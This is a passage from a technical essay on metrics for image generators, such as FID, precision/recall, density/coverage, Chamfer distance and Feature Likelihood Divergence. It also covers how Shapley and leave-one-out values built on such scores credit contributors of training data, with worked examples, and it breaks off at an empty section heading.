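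On real generators, the two measures can still reveal differences that FID misses. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared several versions of StyleGAN trained on faces. One produced good faces with reduced variety, and another produced varied faces that were nearly all visibly flawed. The two had about the same FID, but precision was much lower for the flawed faces, which are unlikely to be the better choice for any use. They also found that BigGAN had a good FID on lemons and broccoli even though its recall was very low. Pictures of lemons don't vary much, so missing much of their variety adds little to FID.

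### Density and coverage

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, keep the balls but reduce the influence of outliers. Density counts how many real balls contain each generated image, instead of asking only whether any does. Coverage is the share of real balls that contain at least one generated image:

$$\text{density}=\frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\#\{i: y_j \text{ lies in the ball of } x_i\},\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{1}{N}\,\#\{i: \text{the ball of } x_i \text{ contains some } y_j\}$$

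Neither measure uses balls around generated images, which tend to include more outliers. In the example, 0.5 lies in the balls around 0 and 1, while 6, 7 and 14 each lie only in the ball around the outlier. Density is therefore $(2+1+1+1)/(2\times4)=0.625$. The balls around 2 and 3 contain no generated images, so coverage is 0.6. A better generator that produces 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 9.5 has a density of 1.25 and a coverage of 1. Precision and recall are both 1 for either generator.

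For a perfect generator and equal numbers of real and generated images, the expected density is 1 and the expected coverage is about $1-1/2^k$. A real image's ball contains no generated image only if its $k$ nearest neighbours in the combined collection are all real, and each is real with a probability of about one half. Naeem and colleagues recommend $k=5$ with 10,000 images of each kind, which gives an expected coverage of 0.969. Precision and recall have no such simple formula. For two samples from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian, precision was only 0.68 and recall only 0.67.

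These benchmarks matter because the choice of $k$ strongly affects the results. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) scored 10,000 images from iMF-XL/2, which generates ImageNet pictures in one step. The last column gives $1-1/2^k$.

| $k$ | Precision | Recall | Coverage | Expected coverage of a perfect generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
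| 3 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Vashist and colleagues conclude that measures based on balls depend too much on $k$. The benchmark largely solves that problem for coverage. It also shows that, with these Inception features, coverage can't distinguish iMF-XL/2 from a perfect generator at any $k$.

Density and coverage have other weaknesses. *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) reports that density is noisy and biased with 10,000 samples or fewer, and that coverage can stay at 1 while the variety of the generated samples changes. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, ran precision, recall, density, coverage and eight newer measures through checks on artificial data. Precision and density each passed eight of the fourteen checks that tested whether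 a measure responded sensibly to a known difference, and recall and coverage each passed five. All twelve measures missed a large difference in one feature when many other features were identical. Artificial data can't show how often these failures occur with images, but Räisä and colleagues advise against using any of the measures to judge whether a generator is good in absolute terms, rather than better than another.

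Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) tried to fix this in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*. Density can hide a bad image. With $k=2$, suppose two generated images each lie in three real balls and a third lies in none. Their scores are 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which average 1, as if nothing were wrong. Clipped Density limits each image's score to 1, which lowers the average to 2/3. It also limits the radius of every ball to the median radius. Salvy and colleagues calibrate the result so that a score of 0.8 means the set is as good as a mixture of 80% real images and 20% bad ones.

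### Chamfer distance

Vashist and colleagues drop the balls and use distances directly:

$$\text{Chamfer-Fidelity}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\min_i\|y_j-x_i\|,\qquad \text{Chamfer-Coverage}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_j\|x_i-y_j\|$$

Chamfer-Fidelity is the average distance from a generated image to the nearest real one, and Chamfer-Coverage is the average distance from a real image to the nearest generated one. Lower is better for both. The poor generator in the example scores $(0.5+3+3+4)/4\approx2.6$ for fidelity and $(0.5+0.5+1.5+2.5+3)/5=1.6$ for coverage, while the better one scores 0.5 for both.

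One test used real ImageNet photographs in place of generated ones. In a set of 50,000, the researchers raised the share drawn from 100 of the 1,000 classes from 10% to 90%. Chamfer-Coverage worsened from 10.09 to 11.14, as it should, but recall rose slightly, from 0.711 to 0.740. FID rose very sharply, from 0.76 to 26.64.

They then compared ImageNet generators using 100,000 images from each. The table shows some of the results. Every column except FID uses DINOv2 features. DiT-XL/2 uses 250 steps per image, and the other five generators use one.

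| Generator | FID | FD-DINOv2 | Precision | Recall | Chamfer-Fidelity | Chamfer-Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting-L | 1.24 | 213 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 68.96 | 57.05 |
| iMF-XL/2 | 1.48 | 139 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 61.67 | 54.47 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.09 | 318 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 76.17 | 62.56 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 1.92 | 109 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 58.00 | 53.91 |
| Priming-L | 0.93 | 88 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 60.66 | 54.09 |
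| IMM, one step | 8.11 | 384 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 80.50 | 59.99 |

Drifting-L has a better FID than iMF-XL/2 but is worse on all five other measures. StyleGAN-XL and DiT-XL/2 have similar FIDs, but DiT-XL/2 does much better on every other measure.

Much of this disagreement probably arises because FID uses Inception features while the Chamfer distances use DINOv2 features. FD-DINOv2 is a single number like FID, but it ranks both pairs as the Chamfer distances do. Priming-L is a better test of what the separate measures add. It beats DiT-XL/2 on FD-DINOv2 and recall but does worse on precision and both Chamfer distances. Its Chamfer-Coverage is only 0.18 worse, so the main difference is in fidelity. Vashist and colleagues support their measure with controlled tests and sample images, which are weaker evidence than human ratings would be.

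Chamfer distances are also hard to interpret on their own, because even a perfect generator doesn't score zero. With Inception features, 10,000 real photographs had a Chamfer-Fidelity of 10.59, while 10,000 images from iMF-XL/2 scored 10.50, slightly better than the photographs. Chamfer-Coverage also depends on sample size. For real photographs, it fell from 10.57 to 9.56 when the sample grew from 10,000 to 50,000, so a fair comparison needs samples of equal size.

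### Too much variety or too little

In *What FID Hides*, Chen proposes a test called ZID that can indicate whether generated images vary too much or too little. It measures how similar the images within each set are, then compares the results with those from randomly shuffling the labels "real" and "generated". If the images within both sets are more alike than chance would explain, the two sets lie in different parts of feature space. If the generated images are unusually alike and the real ones unusually different, the generator has too little variety, and the opposite pattern means too much. ZID combines the results for three definitions of similarity into one score in a way that prevents a strong signal in one from cancelling another. It also gives a p-value for whether the sets differ.

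Chen altered features of real CIFAR-10 images in eight ways, including shifts, changes in spread and changes that leave the mean and covariance intact. Each trial compared 200 altered images with 200 unaltered ones. ZID detected every kind of change in at least 70% of trials. Each of the twelve competing methods, including FID, KID, precision and recall, detected at least one kind of change in no more than 8% of trials, where false alarms alone would give about 5%. FID was the best of the twelve at detecting changed correlations, which it did in 87% of trials. But when Chen compared a mild loss of variety with a severe one, FID gave the severe loss the worse score in only 27% of pairs, probably because its small-sample bias favours sets with less variety. Few people would compute FID from 200 images, so the experiment is stronger evidence for ZID than against FID in normal use.

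In a test closer to ordinary practice, Chen ran DiT-XL/2 at guidance values of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Guidance is a setting that makes each picture match its class label more strongly, and strong guidance gives clearer but more similar pictures. FID, KID and ZID were all best at 2. At 1, average recall was 0.75, but precision was only 0.4 to 0.65. At 8, precision was as high as 0.89, but recall fell as low as 0.025. FID was worse at both 1 and 8, while ZID correctly indicated too much spread at 1 and too little at 8. ZID also indicated too little spread at 2, the setting with the best FID.

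### Copies of the training images

None of these measures detects copying. *Feature Likelihood Divergence* (Jiralerspong, Bose and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary model called "copycat" that returns its training images. Its FID against the training set is 0, because the two sets have the same mean and covariance. Using separate test images as the reference doesn't solve the problem. On CIFAR-10, copycat still scored better against the test set than any state-of-the-art generator, because its outputs are real images from the same source as the test set.

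Precision and recall can reward copying too. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) shows that two copied training images can be enough to score highly on both, if they are the two that are furthest apart. Both are real, so precision is 1. With $k=1$, the ball around each image reaches the other, so it contains every training image and probably nearly every test image, which brings recall close to 1. The usual protocol prevents this by requiring as many generated images as real ones, but a generator can still copy the whole training set.

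Feature Likelihood Divergence (FLD) uses both training and test images to penalise copies:

1. A network, usually DINOv2, computes the features of all the images.
2. The program centres a Gaussian on each generated image and averages these Gaussians into one probability density.
3. It chooses a separate width for each Gaussian so that the training images become as likely as possible.
4. It measures how likely the test images are under the result.

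The third step penalises copying. With one feature, and a single training image at distance $\delta$ from a generated one, the best width is exactly $\delta$. If $\delta=0.5$, the Gaussian still has a density of about 0.11 at a test image 1 unit away. For a near copy with $\delta=0.01$, the Gaussian is so narrow that its density there is practically zero. A copy therefore does almost nothing to make the test images likely. The score is

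$$\mathrm{FLD}=-\frac{100}{d}\log \hat p(\text{test images})-C$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $\hat p$ is the fitted density and $C$ is a constant that makes the score of an ideal generator zero. Lower is better. Unrealistic images and missing variety also make the test images less likely, so FLD responds to all three properties.

To test how well four measures detect copying, Jiralerspong and colleagues gradually replaced generated CIFAR-10 images with altered copies of training images. One measure was the FLD against training images minus the FLD against test images, which is negative when the generated images are closer to the training set. It was the only measure that consistently detected copying under every alteration, although it responded less when the alterations were large. The corresponding difference in FID was small and fluctuated.

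FLD itself is less strict about copying. When the researchers varied two properties at a time, fidelity affected the score most, then diversity, then novelty, except that a set made entirely of copies scored very badly. They defend this order by arguing that a generator that sometimes copies is still useful if it also produces new images. In their comparison of six generators on ImageNet, DiT-XL/2 had the best FLD (1.98) but also the most negative gap (−0.99). FLD ranked the six almost exactly as the Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features did. A buyer concerned about privacy or copyright should therefore check the gap, or the closest matches between generated and training images, as well as FLD.

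### The exchange rate

Any single number used to rank generators implies a trade-off between these properties, which for FID follows from its formula. If a generator has the right average features but their standard deviations are all too small by a fraction $s$, its true FID is $s^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(A)$, where $\mathrm{Tr}(A)$ is the total variance of the reference features. An error that moves the average features by a distance $\delta$ adds $\delta^2$. A 10% loss of spread therefore counts the same as a shift of $0.1\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(A)}$, so the trade-off depends on the spread of the reference set. FID does not measure novelty, and when the training images are also the reference, copying them can improve the score.

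Nobody chose these rates to suit a particular use. In the table of ImageNet generators, StyleGAN-XL has better Chamfer-Fidelity than one-step IMM, but IMM has better Chamfer-Coverage. StyleGAN-XL's FID is much better, at 2.09 against 8.11 for IMM. That ranking might suit someone who wants attractive single pictures, but not someone who needs examples of rare objects.

Developers can also set the exchange rate openly. When Passaro and colleagues train a generator towards a higher reward for each image, they subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original distribution, weighted by an adjustable $\lambda$. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues avoid choosing a rate when they compare versions of StyleGAN. They discard those that another version beats on both precision and recall, and leave the choice among the rest to the user.

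A buyer could discard datasets in the same way, but dividing a budget among contributors still requires a single number. The buyer could calculate that number as a weighted combination of separate measures of fidelity, diversity and copying, and publish the weights before training any generators. The weights would still depend on judgement, but contributors could object to them before any money was at stake.

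## The score as a utility function over training datasets

A buyer who wants to divide a budget by FID needs a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible training dataset. The simplest choice is

$$U(S)=-\mathrm{FID}(G_S,R)$$

where $S$ is the training dataset, $G_S$ is the generator that a fixed training recipe produces from it, and $R$ is a fixed set of real images that represents the buyer's goal.

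Data valuation researchers usually define utility this way, as the measured performance of a model trained on the data. For a classifier, the measure is typically accuracy on held-out examples. *Influence Estimation for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Terashita, Ohashi and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to image generators. It defined the influence of a training image as the change in a score, such as the Inception Score, when the GAN is retrained without that image.

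The utility function depends on the training recipe, so the same archive can have one value for a GAN and another for a diffusion model. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) adds that values computed by retraining describe the average result of a randomized training procedure, not the particular model that someone eventually sells.

### Four premises

The case for treating $U(S)$ as the value of a dataset has four premises:

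1. Purpose: a generator with a lower FID serves the buyer's purpose better.
2. Common yardstick: every dataset faces the same training recipe, feature extractor, sample size and reference set.
3. Precision: the differences between the scores are larger than the errors in measuring them.
4. Scale: the size of a difference has meaning, so a fall of 10 points is worth the same whether FID starts at 100 or at 20.

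Choosing the better of two datasets requires only a purpose, a common measure and enough precision to tell them apart. If one dataset leads to an FID of 100 and another to 90, the second is better, and the ranking is the same if FID is replaced by its square root or logarithm. This also applies to picking the best of a thousand datasets.

Dividing credit also requires the premise about scale, because it involves adding and averaging differences from different parts of the scale. This premise can fail even when the other three hold, as in the following example, where lower FID is better, the buyer treats every dataset alike, and all the scores are exact.

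### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Suppose that three archives, A, B and C, offer their photographs to a buyer, who trains a generator on every combination of them.

| Training data | FID |
|---|---|
| None (untrained generator) | 300 |
| A | 100 |
| B | 90 |
| C | 60 |
| A and B | 50 |
| A and C | 10 |
| B and C | 15 |
| A, B and C | 8 |

A contributor's leave-one-out value is the utility lost when only that contributor's data are missing. If $N$ is the set of all contributors, contributor $i$ gets $U(N)-U(N\setminus\{i\})$. Without A, FID rises from 8 to 15, so A gets 7. B gets 2 and C gets 42.

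These values add up to 51, although the three archives together lowered FID by 292. Leave-one-out also undervalues duplicates. If two archives held the same photographs, removing either one would barely change FID, so both would get values near zero even if the generator were useless without those photographs.

The Shapley value instead considers every order in which the contributors could join. A contributor's marginal contribution is the change in utility when their data join the data already there, and the Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders. For $n$ contributors,

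$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\big]$$

The sum covers every group $S$ that doesn't include contributor $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of contributors in the group. The weights give each group size the same total influence.

Three archives can join the training set in six orders. A comes first in two of them and lowers FID from 300 to 100. In one order A joins after B alone, and FID falls from 90 to 50. In another it joins after C alone, and FID falls from 60 to 10. In the remaining two A comes last, and FID falls from 15 to 8. A's Shapley value is the average reduction over the six orders, $(2\times200+40+50+2\times7)/6=84$. The same calculation gives 86.5 for B and 121.5 for C.

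The Shapley value is popular because it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"*, set out:

- Dummy player: a contributor who changes the utility of every group by the same amount gets exactly that amount, so one who never changes anything gets zero.
- Symmetry: two contributors who would add the same utility to every group get the same value.
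- Linearity: if the utility is a weighted sum of two measures, each contributor's value is the same weighted sum of their values under the two measures.
- Efficiency: the values add up to the total utility, measured from the utility of having no data. In the example, they add up to 292.

The axioms describe how to divide a total once someone has chosen the utility function, but they give no reason to choose FID over its logarithm.

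### The same scores on another scale

B has a higher Shapley value than A when utility is $-\mathrm{FID}$. The next table repeats the calculation with the square root and the natural logarithm of the same eight scores.

| Utility | A | B | C | A or B ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\mathrm{FID}$ | 84.0 | 86.5 | 121.5 | B, by 2.5 |
| $-\sqrt{\mathrm{FID}}$ | 3.95 | 3.86 | 6.68 | A, by 0.10 |
| $-\ln\mathrm{FID}$ | 0.97 | 0.82 | 1.83 | A, by 0.15 |

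If the buyer divides \$10,000 in proportion to these values, B gets \$2,962 with plain FID and \$2,269 with the logarithm. C's payment rises from \$4,161 to \$5,048. The photographs, the generators and the order of the eight scores are the same in both cases.

A formula from Wang and Jia for the difference between two Shapley values helps explain the reversal. With three contributors it becomes

$$\phi_A-\phi_B=\tfrac12\big[U(A)-U(B)\big]+\tfrac12\big[U(AC)-U(BC)\big]$$

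Dataset B is better than A when each is used alone, with an FID of 90 against 100, but A is better when combined with C, with an FID of 10 against 15. Measured in FID points, B's advantage of 10 is larger than A's advantage of 5. On a logarithmic scale, A comes out ahead, because the gap between 15 and 10 is nearly four times as large as the gap between 100 and 90. Whoever uses the scores has to decide separately how much an improvement to a poor generator is worth compared with an improvement to a good one.

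C comes first on every such scale because it beats A both alone (60 against 100) and alongside B (15 against 50), and beats B both alone and alongside A. A buyer can check whether one contributor does better than another in every matching comparison. If so, their order doesn't depend on the scale, although the sizes of their payments do.

Leave-one-out rankings are also the same under all three utilities. Each leave-one-out value compares the full dataset with a dataset that lacks one contributor, so the ranking depends only on how the utility orders the reduced datasets. The contributors rank C, A, B in every case, but the ratio of A's value to B's falls from 3.5 with plain FID to 2.8 with the logarithm.

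The most convincing way to give differences in utility a meaning is to measure utility in money. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) points out that utility in game theory originally meant the reward that a group could earn on its own. Suppose the buyer can sell a generator for \$30,000 if its FID is below 20, and can't sell it otherwise. Then only AC, BC and ABC have value, and the Shapley values are \$5,000 for A, \$5,000 for B and \$20,000 for C. These differences have a clear meaning, but the buyer has to know how FID affects revenue, which is probably much harder to find out than FID itself.

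### The score of an untrained generator

Under the efficiency axiom, the Shapley values sum to the utility of the full dataset minus the utility of no data, so the calculation needs a score for an untrained generator. Nobody would use such a generator, and its output depends on technical choices such as how to initialize the network's weights. Yet its score enters every contributor's Shapley value with weight $1/n$.

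If the untrained generator in the example had an FID of 600 instead of 300, A, B and C would each gain 100 points. The differences between them would stay the same, but their shares would become more equal, and C would get 37% of a fixed budget instead of 42%. If the untrained FID were 150, C would get 50%.

This is a bigger problem for FID than for accuracy. A classifier that guesses at random has a predictable accuracy, but FID has no upper limit and no natural starting point. The problem is smaller when contributors supply data for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), because the existing model is a sensible baseline that the buyer could use.

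Plain FID also gives a lot of weight to the first step away from noise. In the example, going from no data to a single archive accounts for about 217 of the 292 points, or 74%, compared with 36% when the logarithm is used. A buyer who uses plain FID therefore pays mainly for the difference between noise and poor pictures, even if only generators with an FID near 10 are good enough to sell.

The buyer also has to decide how to score small groups of contributors, because a training recipe designed for a million images may not work on a few hundred. The buyer might change the recipe for these groups or treat them as if they had no data. If the buyer in the example gives each archive on its own the untrained model's score of 300, the Shapley values become 92.3 for A, 89.8 for B and 109.8 for C, which puts A ahead of B even on plain FID.

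Diehl and Wilson tested how much such choices matter on five standard classification and regression datasets, with each record as a contributor. In one test, they treated groups below a threshold size as untrained and varied the threshold from zero to 10% of the dataset. On a credit dataset, moving from the least to the most favourable threshold raised the typical record's payment by about five times the average payment, and some records gained up to 15 times the average.

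They also compared mean squared error with its square root, the same change as taking the square root of FID. Again, many records changed rank substantially. Across all the choices they tested, between 2% and 5% of records moved into or out of the bottom tenth, the records a data-cleaning program might delete.

Diehl and Wilson also warn that a dishonest buyer could exploit this freedom. Training the models takes a lot of computation, but recalculating the values on another scale takes almost none. A buyer who prefers A to B could look at the eight scores and then announce that the logarithm is the proper measure. Fixing the scale, the baseline and the treatment of small groups before training prevents this, although it doesn't show that the chosen scale is right.

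### When two reasonable measures disagree

FID and its logarithm always agree on which generator is better, but other pairs of measures may not, and values can then change even more. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) calculated values for 100 training records from each of eight public datasets. They used two common measures of a classifier, accuracy and the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases the classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

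They compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when every pair of records is in the same order and −1 when every pair is reversed. For Shapley values, the correlation ranged from 0.95 on a breast cancer dataset to −0.47 on a credit dataset. At −0.47, ties aside, only about 27% of pairs are in the same order in both rankings. The breast cancer result shows that large disagreement isn't inevitable, so it makes sense to test each case.

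The Banzhaf value, which gives every group of contributors the same weight, was more stable on seven of the eight datasets. It puts less weight than the Shapley value on very small and very large groups when there are many contributors. But Banzhaf values don't generally add up to the total. In the three-archive example, they add up to 262.75 instead of 292. B still has a higher value than A with plain FID, but a lower one with the logarithm.

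Tamine and colleagues also developed a way to measure how easily a ranking changes. They place each record on a plane, using its values under two basic measures as coordinates. By the linearity axiom, every weighted combination of the two measures corresponds to a direction on the plane, and the order of the points along that direction gives the ranking under that combination. The further the direction can turn before a given number of pairs of records swap places, the more stable the ranking is.

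This could help a buyer who combines separate measures of fidelity and diversity. Once the buyer knows each contributor's value under both measures, they can check any weighting without further training. The method doesn't cover a change from FID to its logarithm, because the logarithm isn't a weighted sum of the original scores.

These experiments used classifiers and small tabular datasets, not generators and images. They show that the choice of utility can matter a great deal, but the size of the effect could be quite different for FID.

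### Cleaning a dataset with FID

Some uses of leave-one-out values don't depend on the scale. Someone cleaning a dataset mainly wants to know whether FID would rise or fall without a given image. Terashita, Ohashi and Hara (2025) tested this use in *Data Cleansing for GANs*. Retraining a GAN once for every image would take too long, so they estimated the effects from a single training run. They approximated how leaving out an image would have changed the network that judges the images, how that would have changed the generator, and how the changed generator's pictures would have affected FID.

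In the largest test, they took a StyleGAN that produced human faces and fine-tuned it on 3,336 photographs of cats. They used one set of other cat photographs to find the harmful training images and a second set to check the result. Retraining without the images their main method identified improved FID on the second set more than the alternatives did, including random removal and a standard outlier detector.

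Coverage, the measure of variety based on balls around real images, rose from 0.696 to 0.717, while random removal lowered it to 0.691. Density, the matching measure of realism, rose from 0.738 to 0.778, but random removal also raised it to 0.772, so most of that gain may not come from the choice of images. The cat experiment was run only once because of its cost, so the small differences are hard to interpret.

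Many of the images with a harmful effect were decent photographs of yellow striped cats, which were common in the dataset, while the most helpful images showed rarer kinds of cat. On handwritten digits, the method mostly selected 1s and 7s, which the original generator produced too often. An image's value under FID therefore depends on what else is in the dataset. A photographer's excellent pictures of striped cats could get a negative value because other people had already supplied so many.

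A theoretical result for whole datasets points in the same direction. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, prove that with many contributors, $I$ in total, the Shapley value of contributor $i$ is approximately

$$\phi_i\approx\frac{n_i}{\bar n}\,c_i\,\frac{1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{I-1}}{I}$$

Here $n_i$ is the size of the contributor's dataset, and $\bar n$ is the average size of the others. The number $c_i$ measures how far the contributor's data differ from the rest in a direction that raises utility, and is negative if they differ in a direction that lowers it.

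If an archive has the same mix of images as everyone else's, $c_i$ is zero and so is the approximate value. This is partly because the proof assumes that utility changes smoothly with the mix of the data and doesn't depend on the amount. Real generators usually benefit from more images of the same kind, up to a point, so the formula probably undervalues large, ordinary archives.

### Crediting contributors without full retraining

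The number of possible groups doubles with each new contributor. Three archives require eight scores, and 20 contributors would require 1,048,576. Researchers therefore estimate Shapley values from a sample of groups, but they must still train a generator for each sampled group.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, made this practical for diffusion models of moderate size. They define the utility as any number that describes a model's overall output, and name FID and the Inception Score as possible choices. Their method has four steps:

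1. Start with the model trained on everyone's data and prune it, which means removing the weights closest to zero. Then train the smaller model briefly on all the data to recover its quality.
2. Choose random groups of contributors. For each group, fine-tune the pruned model on that group's data alone, for between 200 and 1,000 steps depending on the dataset.
3. Generate images with each fine-tuned model and calculate the score.
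4. Find the contributor values that, when added up for each group, best match these scores. The values must add up to the difference between the full model's score and the untrained model's score.

Fine-tuning on one group's data is meant to remove the other contributors' influence, so that the model resembles one never trained on their data. Lin and colleagues prove that the approximation error stays bounded as fine-tuning continues, but the proof assumes that the training problem is convex, which it isn't for neural networks. In their experiments, the approximation generally improved with more fine-tuning.

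They tested the method on three datasets, and none of the main experiments used FID:

- CIFAR-20 contains 10,000 tiny photographs in 20 classes. The contributors are the 20 workers who each checked the images of one class, and the utility is the Inception Score.
- The CelebA-HQ test used 895 portraits of 50 celebrities, who count as the contributors. The utility is diversity. Lin and colleagues sorted the generated faces into 20 clusters and calculated the entropy, which is highest when the faces are spread evenly over the clusters.
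- The ArtBench test used 5,000 Post-Impressionist paintings by 258 artists. The utility comes from an aesthetic predictor, which rated 50 generated pictures. Lin and colleagues took the 90th percentile of the ratings, because a user might keep only the best pictures.

Pruning reduced the CIFAR-20 model from 35.7 million to 19.8 million weights and the portrait model from 274 million to 70.9 million. For the paintings, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion by training a small set of added weights, which they cut from 5.1 million to 2.6 million. Fine-tuning and scoring took 10 to 23 minutes per group, which was 5.3 times as fast as full retraining for CIFAR-20, 10.4 times for the portraits and 18.6 times for the paintings.

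To check the values, they drew 100 new groups, each with half of the contributors, and trained a full model from scratch on each group's data. They summed the estimated values of each group's members and compared the ranking of these sums with that of the models' actual scores. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation in percent, where 100 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

| Method | CIFAR-20 | Portraits | Paintings |
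|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values with pruning and fine-tuning | 61.48 | 26.34 | 61.44 |
| Leave-one-out | 30.66 | −1.22 | 3.74 |
| Highest pixel similarity | −31.80 | 21.70 | 14.61 |
| D-TRAK | 10.90 | −27.23 | 11.30 |
| Average aesthetic rating of the artist's own paintings | – | – | 24.85 |

D-TRAK uses gradients to estimate how each training image affects particular generated images. Lin and colleagues added up these estimates for each contributor. Pixel similarity compares the training images directly with generated ones.

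The new method clearly did best on CIFAR-20 and the paintings, but a correlation of 61% accounts for only about 38% of the variation in the ranks. On the portraits, the new method accounts for about 7%, and its 95% confidence interval overlaps with that of pixel similarity. That seems too weak a basis for paying individual people different amounts.

Lin and colleagues also removed the 40% of contributors with the highest values and trained the model again. On CIFAR-20, the Inception Score fell by 23.2%, compared with 17.3% when they used leave-one-out to choose whom to remove. For the portraits, diversity fell by 7.8%, compared with 6.6% when they used pixel similarity. For the paintings, the aesthetic score fell by only 1.9%, but none of the three alternatives tested produced a larger fall.

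When they instead kept only the top 60% of contributors, the Inception Score rose by 17.0% and the diversity of the portraits by 20.0%, compared with the model trained on everyone's data. So the values identified both the contributors whose removal raised the score and those whose removal lowered it.

*SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) avoids training a model for each group. Its method applies when prompts or labels identify the contributors, for example by an artist's name. To estimate the score of a group of artists, Lu and colleagues use the model trained on all the data to generate pictures from only those artists' prompts, then score the pictures. They report that this predicts the scores of retrained models better than earlier methods do, with much less computation, in tests of image quality, aesthetics and the variety of fashion products.

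This shortcut assumes that removing some artists would hardly change how the model responds to prompts for the others. If one artist's landscapes also improve the model's pictures in another artist's style, the method credits the second artist for the improvement.

The possible error also depends on the scale of the score. Suppose the shortcut's pictures differ from those of a retrained model by a distance of 1 in feature space. If the retrained model has an FID of 100, its distance from the reference is 10, so the shortcut's distance could be as large as 11 and its FID as high as 121, an error of 21 points. If the retrained model has an FID of 9, the shortcut's FID could be as high as 16, an error of 7 points. With the square root of FID, the error is at most 1 in both cases.

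### Predicting a score and measuring value

Experiments by Lin and colleagues show that estimated Shapley values can help predict how a model's score changes when contributors leave. This supports the method as an approximation to retraining, but does not show whether the score is a good measure of what the contributors provided.

In CIFAR-20, each contributor checked one class, so keeping the top 60% of contributors meant dropping eight of the 20 classes. The Inception Score rose by 17%, but someone who wanted pictures of all 20 classes would hardly consider a model trained on only 12 an improvement. FID against photographs of all 20 classes would probably have got worse. Even perfect predictions of the Inception Score wouldn't resolve this disagreement.

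It is also unclear whether the payments would reward careful labelling. Lin and colleagues interpret a high value as a sign of careful labelling, and they found that Inception classified images from the top classes, such as motorcycles and buses, more confidently. But each worker handled a different class, so the experiment can't show whether a high value comes from careful work or from objects that Inception recognises easily. A worker who did an excellent job on a difficult class could be paid less than a careless worker with an easy one.

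Prediction tests can give some evidence about which scale to use. In the example with three archives, adding the exact Shapley values for plain FID predicts scores of 129.5 for AB, 94.5 for AC and 92 for BC. The real scores are 50, 10 and 15, so the prediction wrongly ranks BC ahead of AC. With the logarithm, the predictions are about 50, 18 and 21, which are much closer and in the right order.

The logarithm works better here because the archives' contributions come closer to adding up on that scale. This is a reason to use it for predicting the scores of new combinations, but not for paying B \$693 less, because how well contributions add up isn't necessarily related to what the buyer gains from a better generator.

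Lin and colleagues argue that the efficiency axiom is useful for payments because it makes the values add up to the model's performance, so they can directly quantify each contributor's reward. That works if performance is measured in dollars. With FID, the values add up to 292 points, and converting points into dollars at a constant rate assumes that every point is worth the same.

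## How the reference set decides which dataset wins

All eight scores in the three-archive example used one reference set, and another could have ranked the archives differently. Suppose dataset X contains studio portraits and dataset Y contains street photographs, and a buyer trains a generator on each with the same recipe. X's generator will have the lower FID if the reference set contains studio portraits, and Y's will if it contains street photographs. The ranking reverses even though each comparison scores both generators against the same real images.

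A single feature is enough to put numbers on this. Let the feature measure how cluttered a picture is, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for the portraits, and mean 4 and standard deviation 2 for the street photographs. If each generator reproduces its training data perfectly, the one-feature formula gives these scores:

| Reference set | Mean | Standard deviation | FID of X | FID of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
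| Studio portraits | 0 | 1 | 0 | 17 |
| Street photographs | 4 | 2 | 17 | 0 |
| Half portraits, half street | 2 | 2.55 | 6.40 | 4.30 |
| 90% portraits, 10% street | 0.4 | 1.66 | 0.59 | 13.08 |
| Family snapshots | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 9.25 |

Y wins on the equal mixture because the mixture varies more than either dataset, and Y is the more varied of the two.

### Three ways to choose the reference

Papers on new generators usually compare the output with the data the generator learned from. This measures how well a recipe imitates a particular dataset, so it suits comparing generators trained on the same data but not comparing datasets. In the example, both X and Y would score 0 against themselves. With imperfect generators, the dataset that is easier to imitate gets the better score, so an archive with thousands of copies of one photograph would do very well. If the generators for X and Y each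 lost 10% of their data's spread, X would score 0.01 and Y would score 0.04, only because street photographs have more spread to lose.

The buyer could instead pool all the archives and use the pool as the reference. The score then measures how well a single dataset reproduces the combined collection. This makes whatever people happened to offer the standard, and large archives influence it more than small ones. In the example, X has the lower FID once portraits make up more than about 56% of the pool. Contributors could therefore gain by uploading near-duplicates to pull the reference towards their own pictures.

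An independent target set avoids both problems. The buyer collects real images of the kind the generator should produce, and the score measures how close each dataset brings the generator to them. Only this choice fits the premise that a lower FID serves the buyer's purpose. The target set has to be large, because a small reference set adds bias that extra generated images can't remove. It also has to stay separate from the archives, because a contributor who owned copies of the target photographs could get an excellent score by supplying them.

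### One generator, six reference sets

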